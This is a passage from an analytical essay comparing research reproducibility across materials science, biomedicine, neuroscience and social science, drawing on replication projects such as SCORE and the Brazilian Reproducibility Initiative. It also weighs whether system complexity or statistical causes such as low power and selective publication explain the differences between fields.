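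Sholl, Jongwoo Park and Joshua Howe checked how well published carbon dioxide isotherms for metal–organic frameworks agree. They used existing measurements, searching thousands of papers for frameworks that different groups had measured under comparable conditions, and required at least four independent studies of each. Only nine frameworks qualified, according to Georgia Tech's *One in Five Materials Chemistry Papers May be Wrong, Study Suggests*. About a fifth of the results were outliers, far outside the normal error bars. The outlier rate fell slightly when the search widened. *Examination of Replicate Syntheses of Metal Organic Frameworks* (Sholl, 2026) reports a total of 1,062 replicate isotherms from a series of such papers, of which 16.5% were outliers.

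An outlier here is a result that disagrees with the others, so if most groups made the same mistake, the one that got it right would be the outlier. Among the other four-fifths of results, curves for the same material still vary noticeably, and Sholl advises great scepticism towards any single experiment that puts one material 15 or 20% ahead of another.

Laboratories can get much more reproducible results than this when they pay careful attention to how everyone handles and prepares the samples. In studies of reference materials that took this care, the isotherms had uncertainties below 0.09 millimoles of gas per gram.

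Better methods have made other measurements more reliable. Sholl describes a 1990 study in which many laboratories measured how strongly dilute polymer solutions resist stretching. Their results differed by a factor of about a thousand, even though all the samples were prepared at one location. In response, researchers developed more reliable methods and demonstrated them in a second multi-laboratory study. Changing the method does not change the number of molecules in a solution, so this improvement is hard to explain with a theory that ties reproducibility to the number of components.

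Calculations can add variation after measurement. Chemists estimate a material's internal surface area from nitrogen isotherms. A group of more than 40 authors compared how people did this and found wide variability in the data processing alone, so they wrote standard software for it.

### How rarely anyone repeats a synthesis

For most metal-organic frameworks, nobody knows whether the synthesis can be repeated. In *Does repeat synthesis in materials chemistry obey a power law?*, Agrawal, Han and colleagues (2019) randomly selected 130 frameworks, first reported between 2007 and 2013, from a database of thousands. They searched the more than 4,600 papers that cited the original reports for signs that someone had made the material again. For 115 of the 130, they found no repeat reported by 2018.

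Some of the repeats came from the chemists who first made the material. *Toward Reliable and Reproducible Research in Organic Photocatalysis by Carbon Nitride* reports that other groups had reproduced only 6% of the 130 frameworks.

Agrawal and colleagues proposed that the number of times a material's synthesis is repeated follows a power law, in which higher counts are rarer by a fixed mathematical rule. The rule fitted many frameworks, but a handful of "supermaterials" had far more repeats than it predicts, and chemists have made some of these hundreds of times.

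Giving chemists more time made little difference. Sholl extended the search to 2024 and examined another 1,339 citing publications, and the number of frameworks without a reported repeat fell from 115 to 108. There were 58 repeats in total, and a single framework accounted for 18 of them.

These counts record whether anyone reported a repeat, so they are not failure rates. Agrawal and colleagues found hints that chemists often repeat a synthesis without reporting it, perhaps because journals and readers have little interest in a successful repeat. Some unreported repeats may also have failed. There is some reason to worry about claims that nobody has retested. Sholl cites an analysis of more than 1,000 claims about immunity in fruit flies, which found 45 that nobody had retested. When researchers retested them, a large fraction failed.

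The outlier study probably covered unusually popular materials, because it included a framework only if several groups had measured it. The error rate among them may not apply to the great majority of frameworks, which were made once by a single group.

### Fifteen programs, one set of equations

Materials science also has a clear success in computing. Density functional theory is an approximate form of quantum mechanics that calculates the energy of a solid from how densely its electrons are packed at each point. Several teams have written programs that do this, and each handles the numerical details differently. Sholl mentions a comparison of these programs as an example of a multi-laboratory study of calculations instead of experiments.

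Kurt Lejaeghere and colleagues published that comparison in *Science* in 2016. They took 15 codes in 40 variants and used them to calculate how the energy of a crystal changes as it is squeezed or stretched, for 71 chemical elements. All the codes used the same version of the theory, so in principle they should have given the same curves. For each pair of codes $a$ and $b$, the team measured the gap between the two energy curves over a range of volumes:

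$$\Delta = \sqrt{\frac{1}{V_2 - V_1}\int_{V_1}^{V_2}\left[E_a(V) - E_b(V)\right]^2 dV}$$

Here $E_a(V)$ is the energy per atom that code $a$ gives at volume $V$. Both curves are shifted so that their lowest points are at the same energy, and the range runs from 6% below the equilibrium volume to 6% above it. The recent codes mostly agreed to within about a thousandth of an electronvolt per atom, while older methods agreed less well. The disagreements between recent codes were comparable to those between different high-precision experiments.

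The comparison shows that different people can program the same equations and get the same answer, even for a solid with an enormous number of interacting electrons. It doesn't show that the equations describe real crystals correctly, since codes that share an approximation also share its errors. The comparison was also easier than a synthesis, because every team could specify the crystal exactly and damp reagents couldn't affect the result.

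### Biology: the Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative

The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative drew on the published biomedical research of a whole country, whereas most large replication projects in biology have worked on selected papers in one speciality. Its coordinators searched papers from 1998 to 2017 with mainly Brazilian authors for experiments that used one of three common methods: the MTT assay, which uses a dye to test whether cultured cells are alive and active; RT-PCR, which measures how strongly a gene is switched on; and the elevated plus maze, which measures anxiety in rodents by how willing they are to leave the maze's walled arms. Each experiment had to have a statistically significant result, use commercially available materials and cost no more than about $1,300 to repeat.

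The team planned to have three laboratories repeat each of 60 experiments, 20 per method, for a total of 180 replications. The laboratories received written descriptions of the methods without the original paper or its results, and filled in any missing details themselves. Other researchers reviewed each protocol, and the team registered it publicly before the work began. Each replication was to have enough animals or cell cultures for a 95% chance of detecting the original effect.

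Laboratories carried out 143 of the 180 planned replications, covering 56 experiments. A committee that hadn't seen the results excluded 53 of these replications, most commonly because they departed from the protocol, counted the wrong thing as an independent observation, or used samples that were too small. That left 90 valid replications of 45 experiments, and only nine experiments had all three of their replications left.

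The coordinators had settled on five criteria in advance:

| Criterion | Experiments that succeed |
|---|---|
| Original effect lies in the prediction interval of the replications | 17 of 39 (44%) |
| At least half of the laboratories judged that the result had replicated | 19 of 45 (42%) |
| Combined effect lies in the original's 95% confidence interval | 13 of 45 (29%) |
| At least half of the replications are significant in the original direction | 10 of 45 (22%) |
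| Combined result is significant in the original direction | 9 of 45 (20%) |

The rate based on the laboratories' own judgement is high partly because many laboratories accepted any effect in the right direction, regardless of the statistical results. Twelve experiments (27%) met at least half of the applicable criteria. The coordinators also tried every combination of criterion, set of experiments and statistical method they considered reasonable. The resulting rates ranged from 0 to 78%, with a median of 25%, and half fell between 19 and 33%.

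The committee rejected more than a third of the completed work, but including that work changed the rates very little. Many replications were noisier than planned and so had less statistical power than intended. Among the 35 experiments that still had adequate power, 26% gave a significant result in the original direction, only slightly more than 20%.

The median difference between the two groups was 80% in the original papers and 8% in the replications. The effect was smaller in 41 of the 45 experiments. Some shrinkage is normal when a project replicates only significant results, because chance will have inflated some of them.

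The Initiative tested both cells in a dish and whole animals. If the argument is right, rodent experiments should repeat less well, because a rodent has far more interacting parts than a dish of one type of cell. The results tend to support this. When effects were measured as the ratio of the higher group average to the lower one, the original effects were larger than the replicated ones by a median factor of 1.51 for the MTT assay, 1.75 for RT-PCR and 2.01 for the maze. Replicators also deviated more from the protocol in animal experiments than in cell-line experiments.

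Experiments on cell lines had less exaggerated effects, but the link is weak. The correlation between using cell lines and exaggeration was −0.26 ($p = 0.08$), and the coordinators tested so many possible predictors that a few such correlations could easily arise by chance. Cell work and use of the MTT assay also overlap so much that the data can't separate the effect of the organism from that of the method.

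The replications of an experiment agreed with each other better than with the original. The typical gap between the original and a replication was 1.21 times the gap between two replications, and 1.55 times for the maze experiments. So some of the disagreement came from the published papers. But the replicating laboratories still disagreed considerably with one another, and selective publication can't explain that, because nobody had chosen their results for being interesting.

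### Biology: cancer papers and mouse brains

In the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, researchers planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 high-impact papers on preclinical cancer research, the laboratory work that comes before trials on patients. They completed 50 experiments from 23 papers. None of the 193 original experiments was published in enough detail for the team to design a protocol without asking the authors, and for about a third of the experiments the authors didn't reply or didn't help.

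The overall results appeared in *eLife* in 2021 and covered 158 effects. When the original paper had reported an effect, the median effect was 85% smaller in the replications than in the originals, and 92% of the replicated effects were smaller. Where both studies gave numerical results, 39 of 97 positive effects (40%) passed at least three of five criteria. Null results, where the original study had found no effect, passed more often (12 of 15). SCORE and the Brazilian project tested only positive findings, so their rates do not describe research as a whole.

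The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of neuroscience groups, compared results between laboratories rather than against an earlier paper. Ten laboratories used the same equipment and trained mice on the same decision task. Each lowered the same type of probe, a thin needle that records from many neurons at once, along the same planned path through the brain. Together they repeated what was meant to be the same experiment 121 times.

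Some results still varied a lot between laboratories, partly because the probes sometimes missed their targets. Another reason was that some standard analyses, such as testing whether a single neuron responds to one aspect of the task, had too little statistical power to give stable answers. Their results agreed better after the team applied common rules for discarding poor recordings.

An earlier study by the same collaboration compared the behaviour of 140 mice in seven laboratories. The mice learned at different speeds, but once they were trained, their behaviour did not differ significantly between laboratories. Behaviour seems to have repeated better than the measurements of individual neurons, although "no significant difference" is weaker than "the same". Weaver's billiard table had the same pattern, with reliable totals and unpredictable individual balls, although a mouse is a very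 different kind of system.

### Social science: old claims, new data

SCORE's replications covered 274 claims from the 164 papers, which were published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals across business, economics, education, political science, psychology and sociology. Replicators used the original materials where they could. Before the work began, other researchers, including an original author if one agreed, reviewed each design. The samples were large enough to give a median 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the original size.

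Of the 274 claims, 151 (55.1%) gave a significant result in the original direction. The share was 49.3% when each paper counted equally, regardless of how many of its claims the team tested. Another 9.7% of papers gave a significant result in the opposite direction, and most of the rest showed no significant effect.

The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that is associated with variation in the other, so the typical finding accounted for about 6% of the variation in the original studies and about 1% in the replications. The original effects were already small, and the replicated ones would be too small to notice in everyday life.

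Rates in the six disciplines ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, with psychology at 49.0% and sociology at 51.1%. Education had only 13 papers, and chance could easily have produced the differences.

About 40% of the papers were replicated with existing data that the original authors hadn't used, such as another survey, and the rest with newly collected data. The success rates were similar, at 51.4% with existing data and 47.8% with new data. But the median correlation fell much more with new data, from 0.28 to 0.11, than with existing data, from 0.13 to 0.10.

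Deciding what counts as the same study is harder in social science than in chemistry. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 American study that used President Obama as a stimulus. Someone repeating the study today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country, and each choice assumes a different theory of why the original result occurred. The sample of papers is also not quite random. Teams started work on 198 of the 1,500 eligible papers, largely choosing studies they had the time, money and expertise to repeat.

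### Social science: the same data again

In a separate part of SCORE, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) took 600 papers and tried to get the same numbers from the same data (*Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*). They called a result precisely reproduced if every statistic matched, and approximately reproduced if every statistic was within 15% of the published value and any $p$-value was within 0.05 of the published one.

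The biggest obstacle was getting the data, which were available for only 24% of the papers. The team could get authors' data for just over half of the political science papers but only about 3% of the education papers. They tested 143 papers, rebuilding some of the datasets from public sources. According to the Center for Open Science, 54% reproduced precisely and 74% at least approximately.

Those figures rose to 77% and 91% when the authors had shared both data and code. They dropped to 11% and 38% when the analysts had to rebuild the dataset, for example by downloading census records and following the paper's description.

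A file of survey responses doesn't change between analyses, so the complexity of society can't explain why a second calculation on the same numbers fails. The cause has to be in the record of what the researchers did: a coding mistake, a missing step or a badly labelled file.

Another SCORE team gave the data from each of 100 papers to at least five independent analysts, who chose their own methods. Only 34% of the new analyses came within 0.05 of the original effect, measured as Cohen's $d$ (the difference between two averages divided by the spread within groups), and 57% came within 0.20. But 74% reached the same conclusion as the original paper, while 24% found no effect or nothing conclusive and 2% found the opposite effect.

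### Which results can be compared

| Field | Object repeated | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials science | Synthesis of PCN-222 by ten groups | Share phase-pure | 1 of 10 |
| Materials science | Synthesis of PCN-224 by ten groups | Share phase-pure | 3 of 10, or 0 if the linkers must be ordered |
| Materials science | Published carbon dioxide isotherms | Share that are outliers | About 1 in 5 |
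| Materials science | Synthesis of 130 frameworks | Share with any reported repeat | 12% by 2018, 17% by 2024 |
| Computational materials science | Energy curves of 71 elements in 15 codes | Difference between codes | About 0.001 electronvolts per atom for recent codes |
| Biomedicine (Brazil) | 45 experiments | Significant in original direction | 20% |
| Biomedicine (Brazil) | 45 experiments | Median difference between groups | 80% in originals, 8% in replications |
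| Cancer biology | 97 positive effects | Passed at least three of five criteria | 40% |
| Cancer biology | Positive effects | Median effect size | 85% smaller |
| Neuroscience | 121 brain recordings in ten laboratories | Between-laboratory variation | High for some outcomes, lower after quality control |
| Social science (SCORE) | 164 papers, new or unused data | Significant in original direction | 49% |
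| Social science (SCORE) | Claims in those papers, where $r$ was available | Median correlation | 0.25 in originals, 0.10 in replications |
| Social science (SCORE) | 143 papers, same data and analysis | Same statistics | 54% precisely, 74% at least approximately |
| Social science (SCORE) | 100 papers, same data, new analysis | Same conclusion | 74% of analyses |

The Brazilian experiments and SCORE's 164 papers are the fairest to compare, because both projects started from a broad sample of published positive results and two of their criteria are nearly the same. Judged by statistical significance, 49% of the social science results replicated, against 20% of the Brazilian ones. If the test is whether the replication falls inside the original's confidence interval, the gap narrows to 39% against 29%. On both criteria, studies of people did better than experiments on cells and rodents, the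 reverse of what Comte's ranking of the sciences would suggest. However, the Brazilian replications were less precise, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

In the Brazilian project, 27% of experiments passed at least half of their criteria, compared with 40% of positive effects in the cancer project. These results are only loosely comparable because the criteria only partly overlapped, one project counted experiments and the other effects, and the cancer project chose papers for their prominence.

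Most of the shrinkage figures aren't directly comparable because they use different scales. If an effect falls from 3 to 0.45 in Cohen's $d$, it drops by 85%. Converted to correlations, for two groups of equal size, the same change is from 0.83 to 0.22, a drop of 74%. A correlation can't go above 1, so it compresses large effects, and effects in laboratory biology are often large. Effects shrank by more than half in all three projects, but it would be unwise to rank the fields by how much they shrank.

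None of the materials figures can be compared directly with a replication rate. The ten-group synthesis tested only whether a recipe gave the right product, not a hypothesis. The isotherm study counted disagreements among published measurements, so "one in five outliers" doesn't mean "80% replicated". The 17% for repeated syntheses measures how often chemists reported trying to repeat one, whereas SCORE's 49% measures how often replication attempts succeeded. These two figures therefore don't show that materials results are less reliable than social science results.

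The comparison of computer codes most resembles SCORE's reanalysis, since neither involved new measurements. But the codes' values for an energy had to agree within a small tolerance, while the social scientists had to reproduce a published table, often from incomplete instructions.

Rerunning a neural network's finished weights is comparable to SCORE's reanalysis, and SCORE's results with shared code suggest how well a rerun can work when nothing is missing. Training a new network from the same recipe is more like making the zirconium frameworks, where ten groups followed one set of instructions and then had to check whether they had made the same material.

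## Whether complexity explains the differences between fields

Results replicated more often in some of these fields than in others, but the order doesn't match Comte's ranking of the sciences by complexity. Complexity could still be one cause among several. Adding parts to a system can make results less repeatable in some ways and more repeatable in others, and some of the usual explanations for failed replications don't involve the system being studied.

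### How extra parts could make results vary

One problem is that nobody records everything. Suppose the outcome of an experiment depends on twenty conditions, such as the age of a reagent or the time of day. A second laboratory matches each condition with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The chance that it matches all twenty is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

A laboratory that is careful about each condition will therefore miss at least one nearly two-thirds of the time. The chance of matching all of them is 77% with five conditions and under 1% with a hundred.

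This calculation is too pessimistic if many mismatches barely affect the result, or if one decision, such as buying the same equipment, matches several conditions at once. The exponent is the number of conditions that matter, which does not necessarily grow with the number of parts. Ten groups tried to make crystals from one recipe, and although the crystals contained an enormous number of atoms, the instructions had only a few known gaps, such as vial size and humidity.

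Small differences can also grow. Coveney and Highfield (2021), in *When we can trust computers (and when we can't)*, divide uncertainty into systematic errors, which might come from differences between instruments, and random errors, which typically come from chaos or from conditions that the experimenter can't control. More precise instruments help little with chaos. If an error doubles at every step, measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely gives only about ten more steps of useful prediction. A system with more parts has more places where small differences can start, but the logistic map shows that a system with only one variable can be chaotic.

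Systems that depend on their own history have a different problem, which is that separate runs can settle at different values. For example, an urn starts with one red ball and one black ball, and someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. The share of red balls settles in every run, but the final value varies between runs and is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Longer runs make the share steadier but don't make two runs agree. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues see this as a problem for social science in particular, and quote a sociologist who compares his field to shooting at a target that has often moved or disappeared "by the time the bullet arrives".

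When the parts of a system vary, it matters which ones a researcher studies. A chemist who tests a pure compound generally doesn't need a sampling plan, because one portion is much like another. A psychologist has to choose particular people, and usually also a single room, culture and set of instructions. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues give the example of an experiment on persuasion, which has to use a specific message even though no message can represent all possible ones. Two such experiments can disagree because they use different messages, even if both are accurate.

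### How extra parts can make results steadier

Self-averaging works in the opposite direction. It is the shrinking of fluctuations in a total or average as more weakly correlated parts contribute to it, and it is why Weaver found a million billiard balls easier to deal with than fifteen. Take $N$ parts that each vary with variance $\sigma^2$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between any two of them. To get the variance of their mean, add up all the variances and covariances and divide by $N^2$:

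$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{x}) = \frac{N\sigma^2 + N(N-1)\rho\sigma^2}{N^2} = \sigma^2\left[\frac{1-\rho}{N} + \rho\right]$$

The first term in the brackets shrinks as $N$ grows, but the second doesn't. With a million parts and $\rho = 0$, the standard deviation of the mean is $0.001\sigma$. With $\rho = 0.01$, it is about $0.1\sigma$, a hundred times larger. That is about the same as for 100 independent parts, and increasing the number of parts to a billion would not noticeably reduce it. Yet a researcher would need nearly 80,000 observations to have a good chance of detecting a correlation that small.

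The urn is a more extreme case. Any two draws have a correlation of 1/3, so the standard deviation of the share of red draws never falls below about $0.58\sigma$, no matter how many draws there are.

In ordinary matter, correlations usually fade over short distances. An atom in a grain of salt affects its neighbours but is almost uncorrelated with atoms on the far side, so the average correlation over all pairs falls as the grain gets bigger, and both terms shrink. People who are far apart can still react to the same news broadcast, which keeps the average correlation up as the population grows.

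Reproducibility also depends on which quantity is measured. Suppose a million voters each toss a fair coin to choose between two candidates, and the election is then repeated. Each candidate's share of the vote will usually repeat to within a tenth of a percentage point, but the same candidate will win both elections only half the time. This is because the share is an average over all the voters, and the winner depends on which side of 50% that average falls. The product of a synthesis may be hard to reproduce for a similar reason when several crystals of similar energy compete to form. That would help explain how ten laboratories can follow one recipe and get different products, even though each product contains so many atoms.

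The number of parts alone is therefore not enough to predict whether an experiment's result will repeat. How correlated the parts are and which quantity is measured also matter, and either can outweigh the number of parts. Theorists use similar averaging to explain why very wide neural networks can give similar results from one training run to the next.

### When a few variables settle the outcome

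In *Science in a High-Dimensional World*, the researcher John Wentworth argues that science works in a world with billions of variables because a small set of them usually determines any particular outcome. His example is an early scientist who times a sled on a slope. For all she knows, its speed depends on the phase of the moon or on foxes running through the woods. She standardises whatever she can and finds that the sled reaches the same speed every time when she holds about a dozen things fixed.

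This may look like a narrow result about an artificial sled, but it also tells her that the other billions of variables make no difference once she has fixed those dozen. Let $X$ be the variables she controls, $Y$ the speed and $Z$ anything else. Then

$$I(Y;Z \mid X) \le H(Y \mid X)$$

The left side is how much learning $Z$ reduces someone's uncertainty about $Y$ if they already know $X$, and the right side is their uncertainty before learning $Z$. If $X$ predicts the speed perfectly, the right side is zero, so nothing else can add information about the speed. If the speed repeats to within 1%, other variables can only affect that 1%.

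Wentworth accepts that everything may influence everything else. A drug, for example, may slightly change the levels of most proteins in an organism. But each protein interacts directly with only a few others, and everything else affects it only through those few, which he calls mediators. He thinks finding mediators is the most valuable kind of research. For instance, if apparently identical yeast cultures sometimes flourish and sometimes die, a biologist might find that most of the randomness disappears when every culture starts from cells of the same replicative age (the number of times a cell has divided).

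A scientist can also hold a variable fixed by accident. If every sled run takes place at normal air pressure, nobody learns whether pressure matters. Repeating the experiment elsewhere can reveal such variables. Wentworth, for example, recalls being surprised when he checked the acidity of deionised water in Los Angeles. He argues that a variable that stays the same across many replications will probably stay the same in most practical uses too.

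On this view, the exponent in the twenty-condition example should be the number of mediators. If a laboratory learns that fifteen of the twenty conditions make no difference, its chance of matching all the conditions that matter rises from 36% to 77%.

One objection to Wentworth's view is that most new drugs fail in clinical trials. A company finds a variable that seems to control a disease and makes a drug that changes it, but patients don't get better, apparently because too many other variables matter. A defender of Wentworth's view can answer that the companies often picked variables that were only correlated with the disease. Between 2002 and 2012, researchers tested 244 drugs for Alzheimer's disease, many aimed at the protein plaques found in patients' brains, and only one succeeded. If the plaques aren't a mediator, the failure of drugs aimed at them doesn't rule out a small set of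 mediators.

I think this answer is too easy, because people can defend any failure by saying that the right variables haven't been found yet. Machine learning models that need many inputs to predict well are some evidence against Wentworth, although someone might still find a simpler description of what they predict. Physics may also be a biased example, since its models may be so accurate because few variables matter in the problems it studies.

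Medical researchers can also test a drug without knowing the steps through which it works. A randomised trial can show that the drug helps on average even if researchers don't control the other causes of the disease, because random assignment tends to balance those causes between the two groups. But the average effect may differ in other patients, so a sound trial may still fail to replicate elsewhere.

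### Particle physics against psychology

If the number of parts decided how well results repeat, particle physics should do far better than psychology. In 1987, Hedges, in *How Hard Is Hard Science, How Soft Is Soft Science?*, compared the two using a statistic that physicists had developed for their own reviews. Suppose $k$ experiments estimate the same quantity, and experiment $i$ gives the value $T_i$ with standard error $S_i$. Birge's ratio is

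$$R = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{(T_i - \bar{T})^2}{S_i^2}$$

where $\bar{T}$ is an average that gives more weight to the more precise experiments. The ratio compares how much the experiments disagree with how much they should disagree, given their stated errors. It is close to 1 if they differ only by chance, and larger if something else separates them.

Hedges compared 13 reviews from particle physics with 13 from psychology and education. Each physics review covered at least ten measurements of the mass or lifetime of a particle such as the muon. The psychology and education reviews covered subjects that included sex differences in spatial ability, school desegregation and the effect of teachers' expectations on pupils' IQ.

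| | Particle physics | Psychology and education |
|---|---|---|
| Average Birge ratio, all studies | 2.11 | 2.09 |
| Reviews with significant disagreement | 6 of 13 | 6 of 13 |
| Studies removed | 34% | 4.3% |
| Average Birge ratio after removal | 1.43 | 1.32 |
| Reviews with significant disagreement after removal | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |

The figures after removal are less comparable. The physicists who compiled the particle reviews left out results for several reasons, including poor data, missing standard errors and disagreement with other results. Hedges removed the psychology studies himself, using a rule that dropped only those whose results differed most from the rest.

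The main weakness of the comparison is that Birge's ratio measures disagreement relative to the stated errors. Suppose two physicists measure a quantity as 100.000 and 100.004, each with a standard error of 0.001. Their ratio is 8, although they agree to within 4 parts in 100,000. Two psychologists who find effects of 0.2 and 0.3, each with a standard error of 0.1, get a ratio of 0.5, although one effect is 50% larger than the other.

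Hedges acknowledges that physical measurements are usually far more accurate than psychological ones, but says accuracy is hard to compare because most psychological scales have no true zero. He also gives examples of physical measurements that were badly wrong. In 1967 and again in 1969, one laboratory measured how well the same sample of the metal gadolinium conducts heat. It claimed an accuracy of 1% and then 0.5%, but the results differed by up to 500%.

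He didn't choose the reviews to be representative, and he picked the psychological ones partly because they used rigorous methods or because he had their data. Some of them also allowed for expected differences, for example between age groups, which removes some of the disagreement the ratio would otherwise measure. The comparison therefore can't establish that psychology is as repeatable as physics. Still, it shows that experiments can disagree by more than their stated errors even when they measure something very simple. Ten measurements of the lifetime of the muon, a particle with no known parts, had a ratio of 3.28.

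### Signs of a hierarchy

In *“Positive” Results Increase Down the Hierarchy of the Sciences* (2010), Daniele Fanelli looked for Comte's ranking in the published literature. He sampled 2,434 papers that reported testing a hypothesis and counted how many found at least partial support for it. The share ranged from 70.2% in space science to 91.5% in psychology and psychiatry. After adjustments for differences such as whether a field was pure or applied, the odds of a positive result were about 2.3 times as high in the social sciences as in the physical sciences, with biology in between. Fanelli argues that researchers in "softer" fields more often find what they expect because they have more freedom in how they choose, test and interpret hypotheses.

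The trend was clear only in pure research. Applied fields had high rates of positive results whatever they studied, and the odds of a positive result were higher in pharmacology and clinical medicine than in general social science. Physics and neuroscience had similar rates. The share of positive results is also an indirect measure of bias, since a field can have a high share because its researchers test safer hypotheses. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues suggest that a complex field can also have a high share because its negative results are less informative and so harder to publish. An effect that fails to appear under one set of conditions in such a field may still appear under others.

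Fanelli and Glänzel (2013), in *Bibliometric Evidence for a Hierarchy of the Sciences*, looked for signs of agreement among scientists in nearly 29,000 papers from 12 disciplines. Papers were generally longer and cited more books and older work in the biological sciences than in the physical sciences, and more so in the social sciences. Physical science papers tended to share several references with a few other papers, as if they clustered around well-defined problems, while social science papers shared references more widely and randomly. Fanelli and Glänzel call the complexity of the subject the best explanation they have, but say the causes are far from understood.

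Researchers can agree about what to read even when their experimental results conflict. The physicists in Hedges's study worked in a field with a strong shared theory, but their measurements still conflicted. Fanelli describes a possible way to reconcile the findings: the sciences differ in their "core", the settled knowledge in textbooks, but may be about equally uncertain at the frontier, where new results appear.

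Direct counts of successful repetitions don't follow the hierarchy well either. *Epidemiological characteristics and prevalence rates of research reproducibility across disciplines*, a review of articles from 2018 and 2019, found success rates of 80% in economics, 66.7% in biomedicine and 29.1% in psychology. But the economics figure comes from only five studies, and excluding one document that didn't clearly report the outcomes of its 37 studies raises the psychology rate to 51%.

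### Sensitivity to context

Fields differ in many ways besides complexity, so comparing studies within one field should be a fairer test of whether complexity matters. Van Bavel, Mende-Siedlecki and colleagues (2016) made such a comparison in *Contextual sensitivity in scientific reproducibility*, using 100 psychology studies that the Reproducibility Project: Psychology had tried to replicate. They asked psychologists to rate how much each study's result was likely to depend on its context.

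NCSE's *Scientific Study Proves Scientific Studies Can’t Prove Anything* quotes Van Bavel's comparison of two kinds of study. African Americans' reactions to an advertisement for a "color-blind work environment" would probably differ between Alabama in the 1960s and Atlanta in the 2000s. A study of how people perceive the shapes and colours of abstract objects should depend much less on when and where it takes place.

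Studies with higher ratings replicated less often, and this remained true after Van Bavel and colleagues adjusted for several features of the methods. The correlation was −0.23, so the ratings accounted for about 5% of the variation in replication success.

In *The association between “contextual dependence” and replicability in psychology may be spurious*, Inbar argues that the link between context dependence and replicability only reflects a difference between two branches of psychology. Cognitive studies replicated 53% of the time and social and personality studies 28%, and the raters also considered the cognitive studies much less dependent on context. Within each branch, the correlation almost disappeared (−0.04 for cognitive studies and −0.08 for social and personality studies). Inbar compares this to finding that people with beards are taller on average, which is true only because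 men are both taller and more likely to have beards.

Van Bavel and colleagues replied that sensitivity to context may be part of why the branches differ. If so, comparing studies only within each branch removes some of the effect they were looking for. Inbar accepts that this is possible but notes that the branches also differ in other ways. For example, cognitive psychologists more often test the same person under every condition. These data can't separate the two explanations.

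Running the same study in many places gives more direct evidence. *Kinds of Replication* describes Many Labs 2, which repeated 28 findings with 15,305 participants in 36 countries. Fifteen findings replicated, and the results depended little on the laboratory or group of participants. The article also cites an analysis of 68 effects from similar projects, which found that the true size of most effects varied little or not at all between laboratories.

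Bryan et al. (2019), in *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate*, consider this a misunderstanding of the argument about context. The projects compared somewhat arbitrary conditions, such as testing people online or in person, and few people think that every change of context affects every result. The low variation is also limited as statistical evidence, because an effect that doesn't exist can't vary from place to place. In Many Labs 2, the variation was greatest among the larger effects. Context may therefore change the size of real effects without explaining why other effects fail to appear.

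Hidden context also does not easily explain why the original studies succeeded. If small changes in conditions often made these effects disappear, the original researchers should frequently have failed to find them too. But over 90% of papers in psychology journals report positive results, so unless the researchers were very lucky, many failures went unpublished.

### Causes that don't depend on complexity

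Ordinary statistics can produce low replication rates in any field. Suppose a share $\pi$ of the hypotheses that researchers test are true. Their studies detect a true effect with probability $1-\beta$, called the power, and wrongly report an effect that doesn't exist with probability $\alpha$. The share of positive results that are true is

$$\frac{(1-\beta)\pi}{(1-\beta)\pi + \alpha(1-\pi)}$$

If one hypothesis in five is true, $\alpha$ is 0.05 and the power is 0.8, then 80% of positive results are true. Cutting the power to 0.2 lowers this to 50%. So does keeping the power at 0.8 and raising $\alpha$ to 0.2, which can happen if researchers try several analyses and report the best one. If weak theory leads researchers to test hypotheses of which only one in twenty is true, 46% of positive results are true even with the original power and $\alpha$. The formula has no term for the number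 of parts in the system.

The possible causes make different predictions:

| Cause | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Complexity, through hidden conditions | Replications are sometimes stronger and sometimes weaker than the original, and laboratories disagree with each other |
| Low power | Studies with more power to detect their effects replicate more often |
| Selective publication | Replications are mostly weaker than the original, but agree with each other |
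| Loose protocols | Laboratories agree better when they follow the same detailed method |
| Weak theory | Fields with theories that predict exact values have fewer false leads, even if they study systems with many parts |
| Incentives | Errors last longer where researchers gain little by checking each other's work |

Replications tend to find weaker effects than the original studies, which points to selective publication. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues, who favour complexity as the main explanation, concede that if an original result is typical of the possible effects, about half of its replications should find stronger effects. *Internal conceptual replications do not increase independent replication success* (Kunert, 2016) reports that 82 of 99 replications in the Reproducibility Project: Psychology had smaller effects than the original. The Brazilian biomedical project found the same pattern,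 although selective publication does not explain the disagreements among its own laboratories.

Kunert also tested whether failed replications are better explained by hidden context or by questionable research practices, such as trying several analyses and reporting the one that works. Some of the original papers had demonstrated their effect more than once, in slightly different ways. If hidden context causes failures, these effects should be more robust and replicate more often. If questionable practices cause them, the extra demonstrations mean little, because researchers who can get a positive result by choosing among analyses can do it twice. The effects shown repeatedly were no more likely to replicate than the others.

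Statistical power affects whether a finding replicates, but sample size is a poor guide to power. *Challenging the N-Heuristic* analysed replication projects in psychology and found almost no correlation between the original study's sample size and replication success (−0.02). The size of the original effect correlated more strongly with success (0.21). These results are compatible with the low-power explanation, because researchers who expect a small effect may recruit more people and end up with no more power than other studies have.

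*Eleven years of student replication projects* (Boyce, Mathur and Frank, 2023) covered 176 replications, of which 49% succeeded. It likewise found that large original effects were more likely to replicate. Studies that tested the same people under every condition were also more likely to replicate. This design removes stable differences between people from the comparison, so it reduces the problem of varied parts even though the people are as varied as before.

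The evidence on loose protocols depends on the field. Critics of failed replications sometimes suggest that the replicators lacked skill. In *No relationship between researcher impact and replication effect*, Protzko and Schooler (2020) found no link between the results of 100 attempts to replicate five psychology studies and the replicators' h-index, which measures how much other researchers cite their work but is only a rough measure of experimental skill. In materials science, the between-laboratory studies of polymer solutions and gas adsorption suggest that better methods and careful handling can greatly reduce variation.

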